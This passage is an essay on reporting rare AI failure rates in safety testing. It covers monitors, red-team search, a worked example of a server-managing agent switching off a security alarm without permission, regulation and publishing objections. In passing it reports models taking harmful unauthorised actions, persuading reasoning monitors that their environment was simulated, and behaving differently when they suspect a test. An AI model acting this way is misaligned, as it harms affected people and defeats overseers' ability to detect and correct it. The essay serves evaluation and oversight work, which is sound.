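For example, a million clean completions give an upper limit of three in a million with a perfect monitor, and 30 in a million with one that catches a tenth of cases. Some failures may escape a monitor every time. When Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning, the monitors missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's arguments that its environment was simulated. For failures that a monitor always misses, s is zero and no number of clean results sets a limit.

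When testers find a failure by searching for it, it is a mistake to report their results as the failure rate for ordinary users. Suppose a team tries 5,000 prompts, changing each one in response to the model's last answer, and finds one that causes the failure. In 20 fresh runs on that prompt, the model fails 8 times. The 40% estimates the failure rate for that prompt, while "one in 5,000" mostly reflects how the team searched.

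Such a finding does establish that the failure is possible. Kaur calculates that a reproduced failure multiplies the odds that the model is capable of the behaviour by 1/ε, where ε is the chance that the testing procedure would produce a false finding. If ε is 1%, the odds rise a hundredfold. The 3 in 25 from Järviniemi and colleagues is also evidence of this kind, since they chose their starting run because the model attacked in it.

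### One result, reported twice

Suppose a developer tests an agent that manages computer servers. It runs each of 40 scenarios 50 times, for 2,000 runs in total. In three runs, all in the same scenario, the agent switches off a security alarm without permission. A poor report might read:

> In extensive testing, the agent very rarely took unauthorised actions (0.15% of runs).

A good one would take two paragraphs:

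> The agent switched off a security alarm without permission in 3 of 2,000 runs. All three failures were among the 50 runs of scenario 17, where the alarm blocks the agent's task, so the rate there was 6% (95% Clopper–Pearson interval: 1.3% to 16.5%). At that rate, ten tries would produce at least one failure 46% of the time. Each of the other 39 scenarios had no failures in 50 runs, which puts the 95% upper limit for any one of them at 5.8%. The average over all 40 scenarios was 0.15% (0.03% to 0.44%). Our engineers wrote the scenarios to give the agent a reason to bypass a control, so they are not a sample of customers' tasks. We fixed the number of runs in advance and excluded none. We tested version 3.1 with the default system prompt, tools and safeguards, at temperature 1 and top-p 1, with a limit of 200 steps and a new seed for each run. A model judge flagged the three failures, and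 two people confirmed them. The same two people read 500 random unflagged runs and found no failures, which means the judge could have missed about ten in the runs they did not read. The intervals do not account for these possible misses. In each failure the alarm stayed off until the run ended, and the agent caused no other damage. We do not estimate a failure rate for deployment because we do not know how often customers' tasks resemble scenario 17.

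All three failures occurred in scenario 17, so readers could wrongly take the overall rate of 0.15% to mean a small risk in every scenario. If every scenario had that rate, three failures would all occur in the same scenario only about once in 1,700 such tests. The developer therefore has good reason to look for a specific cause in scenario 17.

The headline rate of 0.15% also understates the risk from retries in scenario 17. At the headline rate, the chance of at least one failure in ten tries would be 1.5%, compared with 46% at the rate measured in that scenario.

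The overall failure rate of 0.15% is an equally poor basis for a forecast. Applied to a million tasks a day, it gives 1,500 failures. But suppose the agent fails on 6% of tasks that resemble scenario 17 and never on the others. If only ten of the million tasks resemble scenario 17, the expected number of failures is 0.6 a day. If 100,000 do, the expected number is 6,000.

The good report's interval of 0.03% to 0.44% applies only to these 40 scenarios. For an average over new scenarios of the same kind, the clustered standard error is 0.15 percentage points, as large as the rate. The 6% failure rate may be too high because the developer singled out its scenario after seeing it fail. An estimate from 500 new runs of that scenario would be fairer. If 30 of those runs failed, the interval would be about 4% to 8.5%.

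### Rules from public bodies

Neither California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act nor the EU AI Act's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, both from 2025, sets a minimum number of runs or a format for reporting rare behaviour. The California law requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, and the European code calls for developers to send regulators a more detailed report on each model. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 names both among the laws and codes on advanced AI that the company's compliance framework covers.

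The European code calls for at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These help a regulator see what a test was like, but they are unlikely to include a rare failure. In the invented example, five random runs would have a 0.75% chance of including one of the three failures. The code also calls for particular runs that matter for understanding the risk, so the developer would have to decide whether the three failures qualify.

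Medicine has stricter rules. Kaur recounts that regulators approving early drugs took the absence of side effects in small trials as evidence of safety. After failures such as thalidomide, they began to require trials large enough to detect an effect, with a plan registered in advance. AI developers could adopt both practices without waiting for a law, and OpenAI has already registered its forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the results.

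### Objections to publishing rates

A precise rate can mislead when the scenarios are artificial. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models took the action only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about applying these results to the real world.

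This is a reason not to treat such a rate as a forecast, but the rate should still be reported. Replacing "30%" with "sometimes" leaves the same weakness and gives the reader less information. A model's remark that it is in a simulation does not make the result harmless, because Mythos 5 said the same while it was attacking real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model says that it is being tested. They also suspect that Opus 5.5 attacked less than earlier Anthropic models partly because it more often suspected that its alignment was being tested. A report that compares models should therefore state how often each one recognised the test.

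A single catastrophic failure may matter whatever its rate. If an agent has broken into a real company's database, the developer should stop the test and warn that company before calculating an interval. Anthropic published its first account six days after finding the incidents. Because it moved quickly, it relied on the models' own statements for strong claims about what they had believed, which it later regretted. This is a reason to label early findings as preliminary, but not to delay publishing them until a rate is known.

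The rate matters when the developer claims to have fixed the problem. If a failure occurred in 6% of runs on a scenario, 49 clean runs after the repair rule out that rate at 95% confidence. If it occurred once in 23,501 runs, ruling out that rate with the same confidence takes about 70,000 clean runs under the original conditions.

The objection about misuse is stronger, because an exact prompt that defeats a model's safeguards is useful to attackers. A published scenario may also end up in training data, which would spoil it for later tests. But most of the items in the table above reveal nothing dangerous, so a developer can publish the counts, intervals, settings and judge's error rates while describing the prompts only in general terms.

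Outside reviewers can check unpublished material in private. In their work on the July incident, AISI and Anthropic let a small number of researchers at both organisations read the full transcripts and gave a larger group redacted versions. They are also sharing the transcripts with METR, an independent evaluation organisation. The public still can't judge whether a hidden scenario was a fair test, so the report should name the reviewers and state how much of the material they saw.
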